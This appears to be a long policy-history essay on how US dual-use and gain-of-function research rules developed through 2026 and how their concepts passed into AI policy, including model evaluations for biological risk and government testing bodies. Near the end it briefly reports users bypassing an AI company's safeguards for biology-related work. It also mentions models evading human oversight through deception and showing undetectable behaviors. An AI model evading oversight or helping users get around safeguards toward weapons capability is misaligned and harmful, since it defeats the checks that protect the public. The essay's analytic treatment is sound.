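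The guidance was a recommendation, so it had no effect until a department adopted it. The Department of Health and Human Services did so in December 2017, and NIH lifted the funding pause the same day. Bird flu experiments by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's teams were among the first to pass the new review, in 2018. The 2012 and 2014 policies stayed in force, so a flu project might need a university committee to decide whether it was DURC and a departmental panel to decide whether it would create an enhanced pathogen.

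During the H5N1 dispute, critics complained that NIH had judged research it had funded. Moving the decision above NIH partly addressed this complaint, but NIH is part of the department that took over the decision, and NIH staff still chose which proposals to send there.

### One policy with two categories

*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* combined the three earlier sets of rules. OSTP issued it on May 6, 2024, to take effect on May 6, 2025. Part of the policy responded to a 2022 spending law, in which Congress called for consistent review of research that might create, transfer or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs).

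Category 1 was DURC. It kept the three-step structure of an agent, an effect, and then a judgment about the consequences. But OSTP replaced the 15 agents with a much longer list that included every select agent and many other dangerous pathogens, and it expanded the seven effects to nine. It also rewrote the definition. University of California's *Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025), which applies the federal rules to that university's campuses, quotes the new wording. The definition now covered results that people could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification", rather than "directly". The threat still had to be significant, but its potential consequences no longer had to be "broad". The first change mostly spells out what the NSABB had meant by "directly" in 2007, while the second probably brings more research under the policy.

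Category 2 replaced P3CO and lowered the severity threshold for a pathogen with pandemic potential from high virulence, in the 2017 guidance, to "moderate to severe" disease. A PEPP was a pathogen with pandemic potential that resulted from experiments to increase transmissibility or virulence or to overcome existing immunity, whatever the starting organism. A scientist who gave a harmless virus pandemic potential would therefore need a Category 2 review, even though the original virus was on no list. As before, viruses circulating in nature were not PEPPs.

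Researchers had to assess their work when they wrote a proposal and keep assessing it as results came in. The university committee confirmed the category, compared risks with benefits and drafted a mitigation plan. NIH told applicants that work could not begin or continue until it approved the plan, and Category 2 proposals also went through a department-level review. An institution that found a breach had 30 days to report it to the funding agency. According to COGR, an association of research institutions, universities had been especially eager to see how NIH would apply the policy because it funds most of this research.

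Some universities went further than the government asked. The University of California applied both categories to all research on its campuses, regardless of who paid for it.

### Executive Order 14292

On May 5, 2025, one day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order required officials to revise or replace the policy by September 2, 2025. It also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research until a new policy was in effect.

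The 2024 policy had not been fully abolished, and the University of California told its researchers to keep following it wherever their funding agency had not rescinded it. Meanwhile, agencies began looking for projects to stop. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice dated June 18, set out how the agency would end or suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in line with White House guidance. The University of Maine told its scientists they had until June 30, less than two weeks later, to review their NIH projects. The Department of Agriculture issued similar instructions on June 20.

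Like the 2014 pause, the 2025 order stopped research before the review took place. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus and two properties, but in 2025 scientists had to decide quickly for themselves whether a new term applied to their work. The replacement policy missed its deadline by more than ten months.

### The 2026 policy: a ban and a route around it

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and everything it had absorbed. OSTP approved the new policy on July 20, 2026, and the White House made it public on July 28, according to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*.

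DGOF research is work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes come almost word for word from the 2012 list. Changing an agent's host range, for example, is fifth on both. However, work that undermines a vaccine is no longer exempt if it has a clinical or agricultural justification, and a footnote adds "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, to the first outcome. The definition also drops the list of agents and covers any microbe or toxin that can cause disease or other harm. The government has in effect adopted the suggestion that OSTP turned down in 2014.

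Because the policy has no list of agents, it relies mostly on the phrase about societal consequences to narrow its scope. It defines these as a substantially negative effect on an area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. A surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system would qualify, and trade losses in an important farm commodity might too. The effect can include an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous for people to have, so the policy still addresses misuse. But reviewers no longer have to ask whether someone could misapply the results. The policy uses the phrase "dual use research of concern" only in the titles of the policies it replaces.

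The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research at home and abroad. It separately bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern or by foreign institutions and individuals of concern, and restricts such funding in countries with weak oversight. The prohibition does not cover purely computational work unless it involves one of those foreign parties.

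#### Potential DGOF research

A second category, "potential DGOF" research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the same outcomes, again with serious consequences for society. Agencies may fund it only after a review confirms that it is not DGOF research. The lower limit of this category is fairly clear, because experts must think the outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. But the policy does not define the "substantial risk" at which potential DGOF research becomes DGOF research, even though that threshold determines whether an agency may fund a project.

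The purpose of a risk mitigation plan has also changed. Under the earlier policies, the plan allowed DURC to proceed with precautions. The 2026 plan must change the experiment to ensure that no DGOF research takes place, and the policy adds that it is not a plan for how to carry out such research. Good containment and careful communication therefore can't make a project permissible if it meets the definition. A footnote complicates this slightly by telling readers to weigh the possible benefits for medical countermeasures against the possible harm. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* likewise describes the target as research with the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". An applicant might argue from this that a valuable experiment was never DGOF research, but nobody knows yet whether an agency would agree.

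#### Attestations and the review body

Every scientist who applies for federal life sciences funding must now decide whether the proposal is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to the answer in writing. The institution certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful. This reverses OSTP's 2014 concession to universities, which had argued that checking every proposal before submission would waste their time.

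If the scientist thinks the work may qualify, a university committee helps them analyze its risks and benefits before they apply for funding. If the agency wants to fund the work, the scientist and committee prepare a full assessment and a mitigation plan. A single new independent body reviews these for the whole government and aims to make a recommendation within 90 days. The agency then decides whether to fund the work. Officials can request a 30-day review if the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

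The new policy partly addresses Keim's 2012 concern about reviewers with a stake in the research. It bars conflicts of interest on university committees and the review body, and it requires the body to publish its members' names and an annual report. The term "third-party" may still overstate the body's independence, since the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts.

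The review body can also check claims that the rules do not apply. Each year it may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations, the written statements that a project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could comply while auditing almost none. Earlier policies had no such check, so an agency that received no report of DURC had little way to tell whether a university had found none or had not looked.

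A researcher whose work unexpectedly starts to look like DGOF research must stop at once and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognize or report it may lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government can treat one scientist's violation as a violation by the employer. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, so a university that signed a false attestation might face a fraud suit and damages of up to three times the government's loss.

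These penalties are the strongest in any of the policies, but they apply only to people who want federal money. Institutions that receive it must report DGOF and potential DGOF research they carry out with other funds. Those that receive none are "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight and warned that refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal money. The drafters acknowledged that stopping privately funded DGOF research would require a new law.

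#### What exists so far

Counting from July 20, the review body was due by October 18, 2026, and guidance from the funding agencies by November 17. The November date assumes the 120-day period that appears in one section of the policy and in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026); another section of the policy gives agencies 180 days. No announcement of either is known as of early December 2026, though an agency could have acted without much publicity. Universities have until January 16, 2027, to form their committees.

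The delay prolongs the suspension under the executive order, which continues until both are in place. NIH confirmed in July that projects it had flagged as potential DGOF research would stay paused. The 2026 policy has so far changed very little for scientists on those projects. It gives them a way to regain funding, but there is apparently no review body to receive their applications.

### One proposal under three sets of rules

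An example shows how much the rules have changed. Suppose a university team applies for NIH funding to study why a virus that infects one kind of farm animal does not infect another. The scientists plan to alter the virus and test whether any of the new versions can infect the second species. The virus has never infected people and is on neither the 2012 nor the 2024 list of agents.

The project does not meet the first condition of the 2012 and 2014 policies, because the virus is not one of the 15 agents. Nobody therefore has to ask what the altered versions might do to farming, even though the team clearly means to change the virus's host range, which is one of the seven effects. If the team chose foot-and-mouth disease virus instead, the project would meet both conditions, and the university committee would have to decide whether someone could directly misapply the results. If it decided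 that someone could, NIH would probably fund the project with a mitigation plan.

The 2024 policy would not cover the project either, though for a slightly different reason. An unlisted virus that threatens only livestock falls under neither of its categories. Category 1 still depends on a list of agents, which is far longer than before but does not include this virus. Category 2 has no list, but it concerns human pandemics. It would require review only if the team could reasonably expect an altered virus to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill, and nothing in the proposal suggests that.

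In 2026 that gap has closed. The project seeks to alter host range, so it appears to meet the first half of the DGOF definition. It counts as DGOF research if the result could also seriously harm society. Suppose the second species is cattle and an outbreak would shut down beef exports. The policy mentions trade losses of this kind, so the team would have trouble denying the risk. The project is then DGOF research, and NIH can't fund it. The review body would not help, because its role is to confirm that a project falls outside the ban. If instead the altered virus would cause mild illness in a minor species, the team could attest that the work is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research, though an auditor might check.

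The scientists might object that they want to learn which features of the virus matter, not create a new virus, and that an altered version that infects cattle would be evidence for an answer. This is a fair point about their motives, but it would probably fail because the definition also covers research that achieves the outcome or has a substantial risk of achieving it. A better option is to redesign the study to compare natural strains without altering any. They could then argue that a change of host during the experiment is possible but unlikely.

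| Version of the proposal | 2012 and 2014 rules | 2024 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an unlisted livestock virus | No DURC review | No review, unless wide human spread is a reasonable expectation | Banned if it could seriously harm farming; otherwise allowed with an attestation |
| Altering foot-and-mouth disease virus | University and agency review; funding likely, with a plan | Category 1 review; NIH approves the plan first | Very likely banned |
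| Comparing natural strains of the unlisted virus | No DURC review | No review | Potential DGOF research if a harmful change of host has a non-trivial likelihood; otherwise allowed with an attestation |

Under the older rules, the team could have started the redesigned study as soon as the grant arrived. In December 2026, if NIH judged a change of host likely enough for the comparison to count as potential DGOF research, the team would have to wait for the government to issue its guidance and set up the review body, if it had not already done so.

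## Which words and tests passed from biosecurity into AI policy?

None of these policies gave officials power over an AI model. The 2024 policy came closest, recommending voluntary review of computer models that could directly enable someone to design a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or a novel agent or toxin (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*). Its 2026 replacement leaves most purely computational work outside the funding ban. Anyone who wanted to apply the biologists' ideas to AI therefore had to copy them. Some researchers did so openly, printing the original categories beside their own. There is much weaker evidence that the best-known phrase in US AI policy, "dual-use foundation model", came from biosecurity.

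### Seven categories rewritten for language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who work at a French government research center, made the most literal transfer. They took the NSABB's seven categories of worrying experiment, which are nearly identical to the seven effects in the 2012 policy, and wrote a counterpart to each for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It is not clear that the categories still work when applied to these models.

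The first category fits fairly well. In biology it covers research that makes an agent or toxin more harmful. The AI counterpart is the use of language models to write persuasive disinformation, make deepfakes or strengthen cyberattacks. As in the DURC definition, the harm comes from someone else's misuse. The match is still loose, because the biological category assumes that a harmful agent already exists and that research makes it worse. The paper acknowledges that digital agents "do not preexist in nature".

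The category on host range fits AI badly. Grinbaum and Adomaitis interpret it as the falling cost of building and running language models, which increases the number of people who can carry out an attack. Falling costs are a reasonable concern, but a pathogen's hosts are its victims, not the people who use it to attack. A closer counterpart might be malicious code that someone adapts to infect a new kind of computer.

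Two other categories have a different problem. One covers experiments that disrupt immunity or make a vaccine less effective. The paper sensibly compares vaccines to society's defenses against fake content, such as watermarks and fact-checking, which it argues language models have outpaced. But it then adds that models can insert subtle errors into computer code, legal texts and medical statements, and describes this as an emergent property that developers did not necessarily intend. The next category, on resistance to treatment and evasion of detection, becomes "unpredictable and/or undetectable behaviors of digital systems".

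In these cases nobody has to misapply anything. A doctor might ask an honest question and receive a plausible but wrong answer. The NSABB's list has no heading for this kind of unintended model behavior, so it ends up under headings about vaccines and drugs. The paper's recommendations do separate it from misuse, with standard tests for "intentional abuse" and independent human testers to look for "unintentional harm".

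They also reach a much broader conclusion than anything in the biological policies, arguing that research on generative AI can count as DURC on these criteria. The biological list was meant to pick out a few experiments for closer review. If every large language model matches the list, reviewers can't use it to decide which model to examine first. They might not mind this much, since they think much of the value of calling language models DURC would be symbolic and political, but AI policy would then have the name without a usable test. No government is known to have adopted their categories.

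### From experiments of concern to capabilities of concern

Biosecurity specialists proposed a narrower transfer. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, argued that AI developers should use what biologists had learned from decades of work on dual-use research. At least one of the paper's seven authors brought these ideas from the earlier dispute himself: Thomas Inglesby, listed last, told the Senate in 2012 that the H5N1 experiments needed a stronger justification.

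The paper responded to a lack of common standards. Pannu and colleagues compared what 12 AI developers had disclosed about their biological testing by March 2024, and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published specific thresholds for concern. One of Anthropic's thresholds was that non-experts using the model answered questions relevant to biological weapons over 25% more accurately than with Google alone. Pannu and colleagues thought that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" was ambiguous and too narrow. That question is also hard to apply to a model that works with DNA sequences and does not answer in sentences.

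One proposal is for evaluators of AI models to start from the size of the possible harm. They should ask whether a model would substantially simplify, speed up or enable work that could cause a new human pandemic, a comparable outbreak among animals or plants, or widespread environmental damage. The user's intentions do not matter, so the test covers a careless scientist as well as a terrorist. In this respect it resembles the P3CO guidance more than the DURC definition, which covers only research that could be misapplied.

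They also wanted evaluators to test for capabilities rather than knowledge of particular pathogens. A list of pathogens gives a clear rule, but it goes out of date and can make people feel safer than they are. This argument came from biosecurity reports, including a 2006 National Academies study whose co-chair, David Relman, later voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. US officials applied the same reasoning to laboratories when they dropped the list of agents in July 2026.

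Finally, developers should run the tests before releasing a model, and should decide in advance which results would require action and what they would do. To show what the tests might look for, the paper matches each of the seven DURC categories with examples of AI capabilities. These versions of the categories stay much closer to the originals than the versions for language models do.

| DURC category | Counterpart for language models (Grinbaum and Adomaitis) | Counterpart for biological AI (Pannu and colleagues) |
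|---|---|---|
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Fake content that outpaces fact-checking; subtle errors in text and code | Designing viral variants that evade existing immunity |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | AI behavior that people can't predict or detect | Designing genes or proteins that resist drugs, or DNA sequences that pass suppliers' safety screening |
| Changes host range | Cheaper models that allow more people to carry out attacks | Designing changes that let an animal pathogen infect people |

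The biological versions fit better because their subject has not changed. A virus that can infect a new species is dangerous for the same reasons whether a scientist found the mutation by trial and error or with a computer. The AI model only changes how quickly and cheaply someone can find it. For the same reason, the method doesn't extend far beyond biology.

In 2025, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues revised their scheme in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, replacing the seven older categories with those of the 2024 policy. Their new table lists nine outcomes from the policy's DURC category and four from its pandemic pathogen category, with AI capabilities beside each. A "dual-use capability of concern" is an AI model's ability to help bring about an outcome that US policy already treated as a reason to review an experiment. They recommended testing first for capabilities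 in the pandemic category because, unlike a toxin, an outbreak that spreads between people can grow without limit. They judged that scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of the listed capabilities, the generation of viral variants that evade immunity.

Hanke and colleagues, including Pannu and Inglesby, confirm that the capabilities of concern came from the 2024 policy. They also borrow its test of foresight, which required researchers to say before an experiment whether they could reasonably anticipate a worrying outcome. Hanke's group would have developers answer the same question before building a biological AI model. A model would need review if its developers could reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern or planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data.

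Early review works best for models with a single purpose. The developers of EVEScape, for example, set out to predict which viral mutations would escape the immune system, so they could foresee that ability before they built the model. A general-purpose model may acquire abilities that nobody planned, and its developers may discover them only by testing the finished model. Hanke and colleagues make this distinction and propose early review only for biological models. They reuse some tests from rules written for laboratories, but they think the rules themselves are inappropriate for overseeing AI models.

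All of these borrowings are documented, but researchers made them, not a government. They also depend on a policy that no longer exists. The July 2026 rules kept most of that policy's outcomes but dropped its two categories, so the case for testing pandemic capabilities first now rests on the researchers' own argument.

### "Dual-use foundation model"

The phrase that officials did adopt has a less certain origin. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an order on AI, published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined a "dual-use foundation model". "Foundation model" was already an established term for a model that developers train on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The order added a size requirement of at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The model also had to perform at a high level,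 or be easy to modify so that it would, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such a risk:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets;
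- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. Days after the order, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) published a commentary by Paul Scharre, who explained that people can cheaply retrain a model to remove its safeguards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

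Some evidence suggests that "dual-use" came from export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US export rules, also proposed reporting requirements for these models in September 2024. But Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a law firm's summary, shows that the bureau relied mainly on the order and on the Defense Production Act, which is not an export law. The definition also does not mention civil and military applications, which are central to the export rules.

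In substance, the executive order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" is closer to life-sciences policy. It starts from serious harm to the public and names public health among the things at risk. The words "easily modified" limit the definition in much the same way as "directly" limits DURC. (The 2024 DURC policy's wording on minor modification is closer still, but it appeared about six months after the order and so can't have been the source.) The order also required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training took more than 10^23 computing operations, compared with 10^26 for other models. The drafters were evidently more worried about biology than about most other subjects, but the lower threshold doesn't show that they were using DURC policy, which never set a numerical threshold for risk.

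AI researchers had been using "dual use" for years by then, drawing on both traditions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) looked for lessons in practices ranging from review before publication to export controls. It suggested that the default controls for AI might resemble those for cryptography, which governments had tried to restrict through export rules. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) used the phrase "harmful dual uses of foundation models" almost a year before the order. It addressed harmful uses in general and discussed export control as a possible way to limit them.

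Ranjit Singh, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, examines the definition in *Lineage Entries*, a collection by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues. He credits the order with coining the exact term, but traces the idea to a long tradition that includes treaties, export controls, DURC review and professional ethics. He compares the computing-power thresholds to uranium and certain pathogens, which older rules treat as physical signs that an activity deserves attention. His reading is plausible, but it is an interpretation made after the event, and no drafter is known to have explained where the term came from.

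The most likely explanation is that the drafters picked up a phrase that was already common in discussions of AI, where people had stopped separating its two meanings. Even biosecurity experts combined them. In comments to the Commerce Department, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), where Inglesby and several of his coauthors work, proposed judging dual-use foundation models by a biologist's test, whether they could help someone start a pandemic. The center then suggested that the government consider narrow export controls for models that failed it.

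The definition does not cite a biosecurity policy or reuse text from one, so any influence from DURC is inferred. The third example fits neither tradition well, because a model that evades human control may have no hostile user and no military application.

More recent federal policy has moved closer to export control. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump in June 2026, drops the old term and asks developers to let the government examine "covered frontier models", which officials will identify by their cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this category to the sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that later in June the government applied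 export controls to Anthropic's latest model, even though the company had given officials an early look at it.

### AI Safety Levels

Another easily documented borrowing came from biosafety levels rather than DURC policy. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about how it would handle increasingly capable models. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which the company said it had loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels.

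The four biosafety levels set the equipment, working practices and building design that laboratories need for organisms of a certain danger. At level 1, scientists may work on an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, they work in sealed suits or sealed cabinets. The rules are meant to stop a pathogen from infecting the staff or escaping. They are written for well-intentioned scientists who may have accidents, and they don't cover misuse of the results. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams worked in high-containment laboratories, but this could not settle whether they should publish.

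Anthropic kept the idea that precautions should increase with danger. Its level 1 covered systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could provide. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with other tools, or if it showed a limited ability to act autonomously. The company put off defining the higher levels. It committed to having the right safeguards ready before deploying a model that reached a new level, and to pausing training if it could not keep the model secure.

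Many of these safeguards have a different purpose from laboratory safeguards such as sealed cabinets, which keep viruses away from people. At level 3, Anthropic mostly had to stop people from using the model's dangerous abilities, by refusing harmful requests and by protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) from theft. The rules against theft resemble the rules for select agents more than they resemble biosafety rules. Anthropic therefore took a structure from accident prevention and used it largely against misuse. One advantage of this structure over the DURC definition is that it doesn't require a malicious third party, so Anthropic could put autonomous behavior and help with weapons on the same scale.

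Hanke and colleagues refer to a newer scale, "Biosecurity Data Levels", which ranks biological datasets from 0 to 4 by how much they could help an AI model acquire dangerous capabilities, with stricter limits on access at each higher level. Its name resembles "biosafety levels", but again the scale deals with misuse.

### What the shared words made possible

The shared term "dual-use foundation model" let officials study these models before they had agreed on how dangerous they were. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the order's definition when it studied whether to restrict models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out. It proposed that the government collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds set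 in advance, and act if the added risks of open release substantially outweighed the added benefits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also used the term in its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). According to FR Tracker, which summarizes federal notices, the second draft added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse.

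The scope of the agreed term remained unsettled. NTIA noted that its size requirement was already out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was too small to meet the definition, yet it beat an older model with 70 billion on several tests. Evo, a leading biological model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, seemed to meet most of the definition but had only about 7 billion parameters. It could therefore fall outside a rule that officials wrote partly out of fear of biological weapons.

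Biosecurity rules would not have given AI policy a better threshold. In *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observed that the existing rules on dangerous pathogens did not adequately define a concerning level of risk, and asked which framework experts would use to judge AI.

Vague terms also cause practical trouble for companies. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a way to report dangerous AI capabilities to the government. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper independently complained that the definitions were too vague. The paper warns that companies might report too much to avoid liability, or too little if they doubt that the law would protect them. Its procedure is loosely based on how security researchers privately report software flaws so that someone can fix them before the public finds out, rather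 than on biology or export control.

*Governance strategies for biological AI* (Lu and Lewis, 2025) objects to the dual-use framing itself. It argues that the framing encourages officials to compare total risks with total benefits, and to reduce the worst risks while losing as few benefits as possible. In Lu and Lewis's account, this approach assumes that scientists and companies will produce the benefits if the government stays out of the way. But some valuable work, they argue, may not attract enough private money, such as finding new antibiotics or treating extremely rare diseases. They want governments to fund this work and involve the public in deciding which benefits to pursue.

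The criticism applies quite well to NTIA, which asked whether added risks outweigh added benefits. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also concede that such calculations can be manipulated. They cite a study that identified 21 kinds of harm from language models, whereas the benefits are hard to quantify. Totals can also hide who gains and who loses. The plan to redact the H5N1 papers had raised this concern in countries such as Indonesia.

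Lu and Lewis's criticism applies less well to the biosecurity rules. P3CO reviewers had to check that no equally effective and safer method was available and that the research was ethically justifiable, and neither requirement compares total benefits with total risks. The 2026 policy goes further by banning some experiments almost regardless of their benefits. The narrow comparison that Lu and Lewis criticize may therefore come more from the phrase "dual use" than from the tests that biologists developed under that name.

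Singh recounts in Lenhart and colleagues' collection that civil rights and labor groups objected to Executive Order 14110 because its most concrete category of AI model dealt only with national security, while weaker provisions covered surveillance, discrimination and harm to workers. Singh advises legislators to use the term "dual-use foundation model" in laws on weapons, cyberattacks, reporting requirements for frontier models and evasion of oversight, but not in laws mainly about workplace discrimination, surveillance and privacy, consumer protection or job losses.

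## Which agencies and procedures took up AI findings about biological weapons?

The first people to get worrying results about AI and weapons had no office to report them to. From 2023 on, officials assigned the subject mainly to a standards agency, the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and White House staff. The boards and committees that biologists had set up for dual-use research were mostly not involved.

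### The first results, in 2022 and 2023

The earliest widely noticed result concerned chemicals. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, searched for new drugs with an AI model that normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory that works on defense against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak at a conference about the misuse of new technology. To prepare, the researchers had the model look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*.

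These were only predictions. The team made none of the molecules, and anyone who wanted to would still have needed ingredients, equipment and skill. But the researchers admitted that in years of work they had never considered the possibility of misuse, much as the flu experts who commissioned the H5N1 research had hardly discussed it. DURC policy did not cover a computer search for toxic chemicals, because the search involved none of the policy's 15 agents, so the researchers had to decide for themselves which details to withhold. They proposed, among other things, a hotline for reporting misuse to the authorities.

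In 2023 biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing Anthropic's chatbot models for the company. They found that the models could sometimes supply specialized information relevant to causing biological harm, though incompletely and unreliably. That July Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, described the work to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites his 2023 forecast that AI might be able to give people serious help with biological weapons within two to three years. Anthropic published only an outline of its results, so the public could not verify much of this.

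Some of the people who briefed officials on AI findings had worked on the earlier disputes over virus research. Gryphon Scientific, the consulting firm that assessed the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research during the funding pause, also helped Anthropic with its tests. Bloomberg's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) recounts how Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon took a small box of test tubes to a White House briefing in spring 2023 to illustrate what a chatbot had told him. Gryphon's work directly links the virus disputes to AI policy, though through a contractor rather than a rule.

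A few days before Amodei testified, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for biological and other risks. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Pannu (2025) points out that these commitments were voluntary. The companies chose the tests and decided what to do about the results.

### Who got the work

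Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, divided work on AI and biological weapons among existing agencies. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how AI might help people develop biological and other weapons. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which had convened the Fink committee two decades earlier. OSTP had to write rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Developers of the largest models had to send the Commerce Department the results of their safety tests, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

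A year after the order, President Biden signed a more detailed plan, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The table shows its main assignments on biological risk.

| Body | Earlier work | Task in the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, part of NIST | NIST develops measurements and technical standards | Lead voluntary, unclassified tests of new models and tell developers what the government finds |
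| Department of Energy | Nuclear weapons and national laboratories | Set up a pilot project for classified tests on chemical and biological threats |
| Department of Homeland Security | Threat assessment | Supply threat information and help interpret the results |
| National Science Foundation | Funding basic research | Bring universities and publishers together to agree on how to publish computational models and data |
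| OSTP, National Security Council staff and the White House pandemic office | Research policy, security and pandemic planning | Write guidance on computational research in biology and chemistry |

Two of these tasks drew openly on DURC policy. The memorandum required the guidance on computational research to be "informed by" the 2024 policy. The publishing standards were to cover work that might contribute to "knowledge, information, technologies, and products that could be misused to cause harm", which is very close to the DURC definition. These are probably the clearest cases of the US government applying DURC policy to AI, but they were only instructions to write guidance and standards. The guidance was due in April 2026 and does not appear to have been published. By that deadline, Trump had ordered officials to replace the policy it was supposed to draw on.

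The testing program borrowed much less from DURC policy. It had no list of agents, no university committees and no risk mitigation plans. Other agencies that tested AI models had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, and the institute had to report to the president at least annually. Planners of the classified tests also had to make sure nobody would mistake the tests for offensive weapons work, presumably because an international treaty bans such work.

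An AI company with a worrying biological result would deal with a standards agency that had been little involved in the H5N1 dispute. The NSABB, the board that had spent years arguing about dangerous publications, had no role.

### What the testing center does now

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it as the companies' main contact. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities.

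An interagency group of specialists called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) evaluates the models. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news report on the agreements. The report adds that the administration did not disclose the agreements' terms or say what controls might follow a bad result. Officials finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

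So there is now a responsible office, and its staff can test models before public release. Outsiders cannot see what criteria officials would apply to a finding, or what they would do next if a model failed. Pannu told Congress that no federal law requires companies to report their safety results to CAISI. She asked for the center to have authority over a narrow group of biological AI models, using a list of worrying capabilities "akin to" the DURC categories. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, similarly argues that voluntary safeguards are insufficient and that officials need to agree before a crisis on what would trigger action.

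Companies also talk to officials informally. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, citing the Washington Post, reports that OpenAI held several briefings on biological risk with the White House and about half a dozen agencies. The White House's biosecurity staff had shrunk. About 30 people there worked on biosecurity at the end of Biden's term, and at times under Trump nobody did so full-time. The administration closed the pandemic office, one of the three bodies that were supposed to write the guidance on computational research, and reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak began.

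In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* put it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes the case more cautiously. It notes that the users had bypassed the company's safeguards, including some meant to keep out people in certain regions, but that Anthropic called them working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm. DURC policy was written for situations much like this. At a federally funded university, a committee and then an agency might have reviewed the project, but here a company made the first judgment using its own rules.

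### A trial with 153 novices

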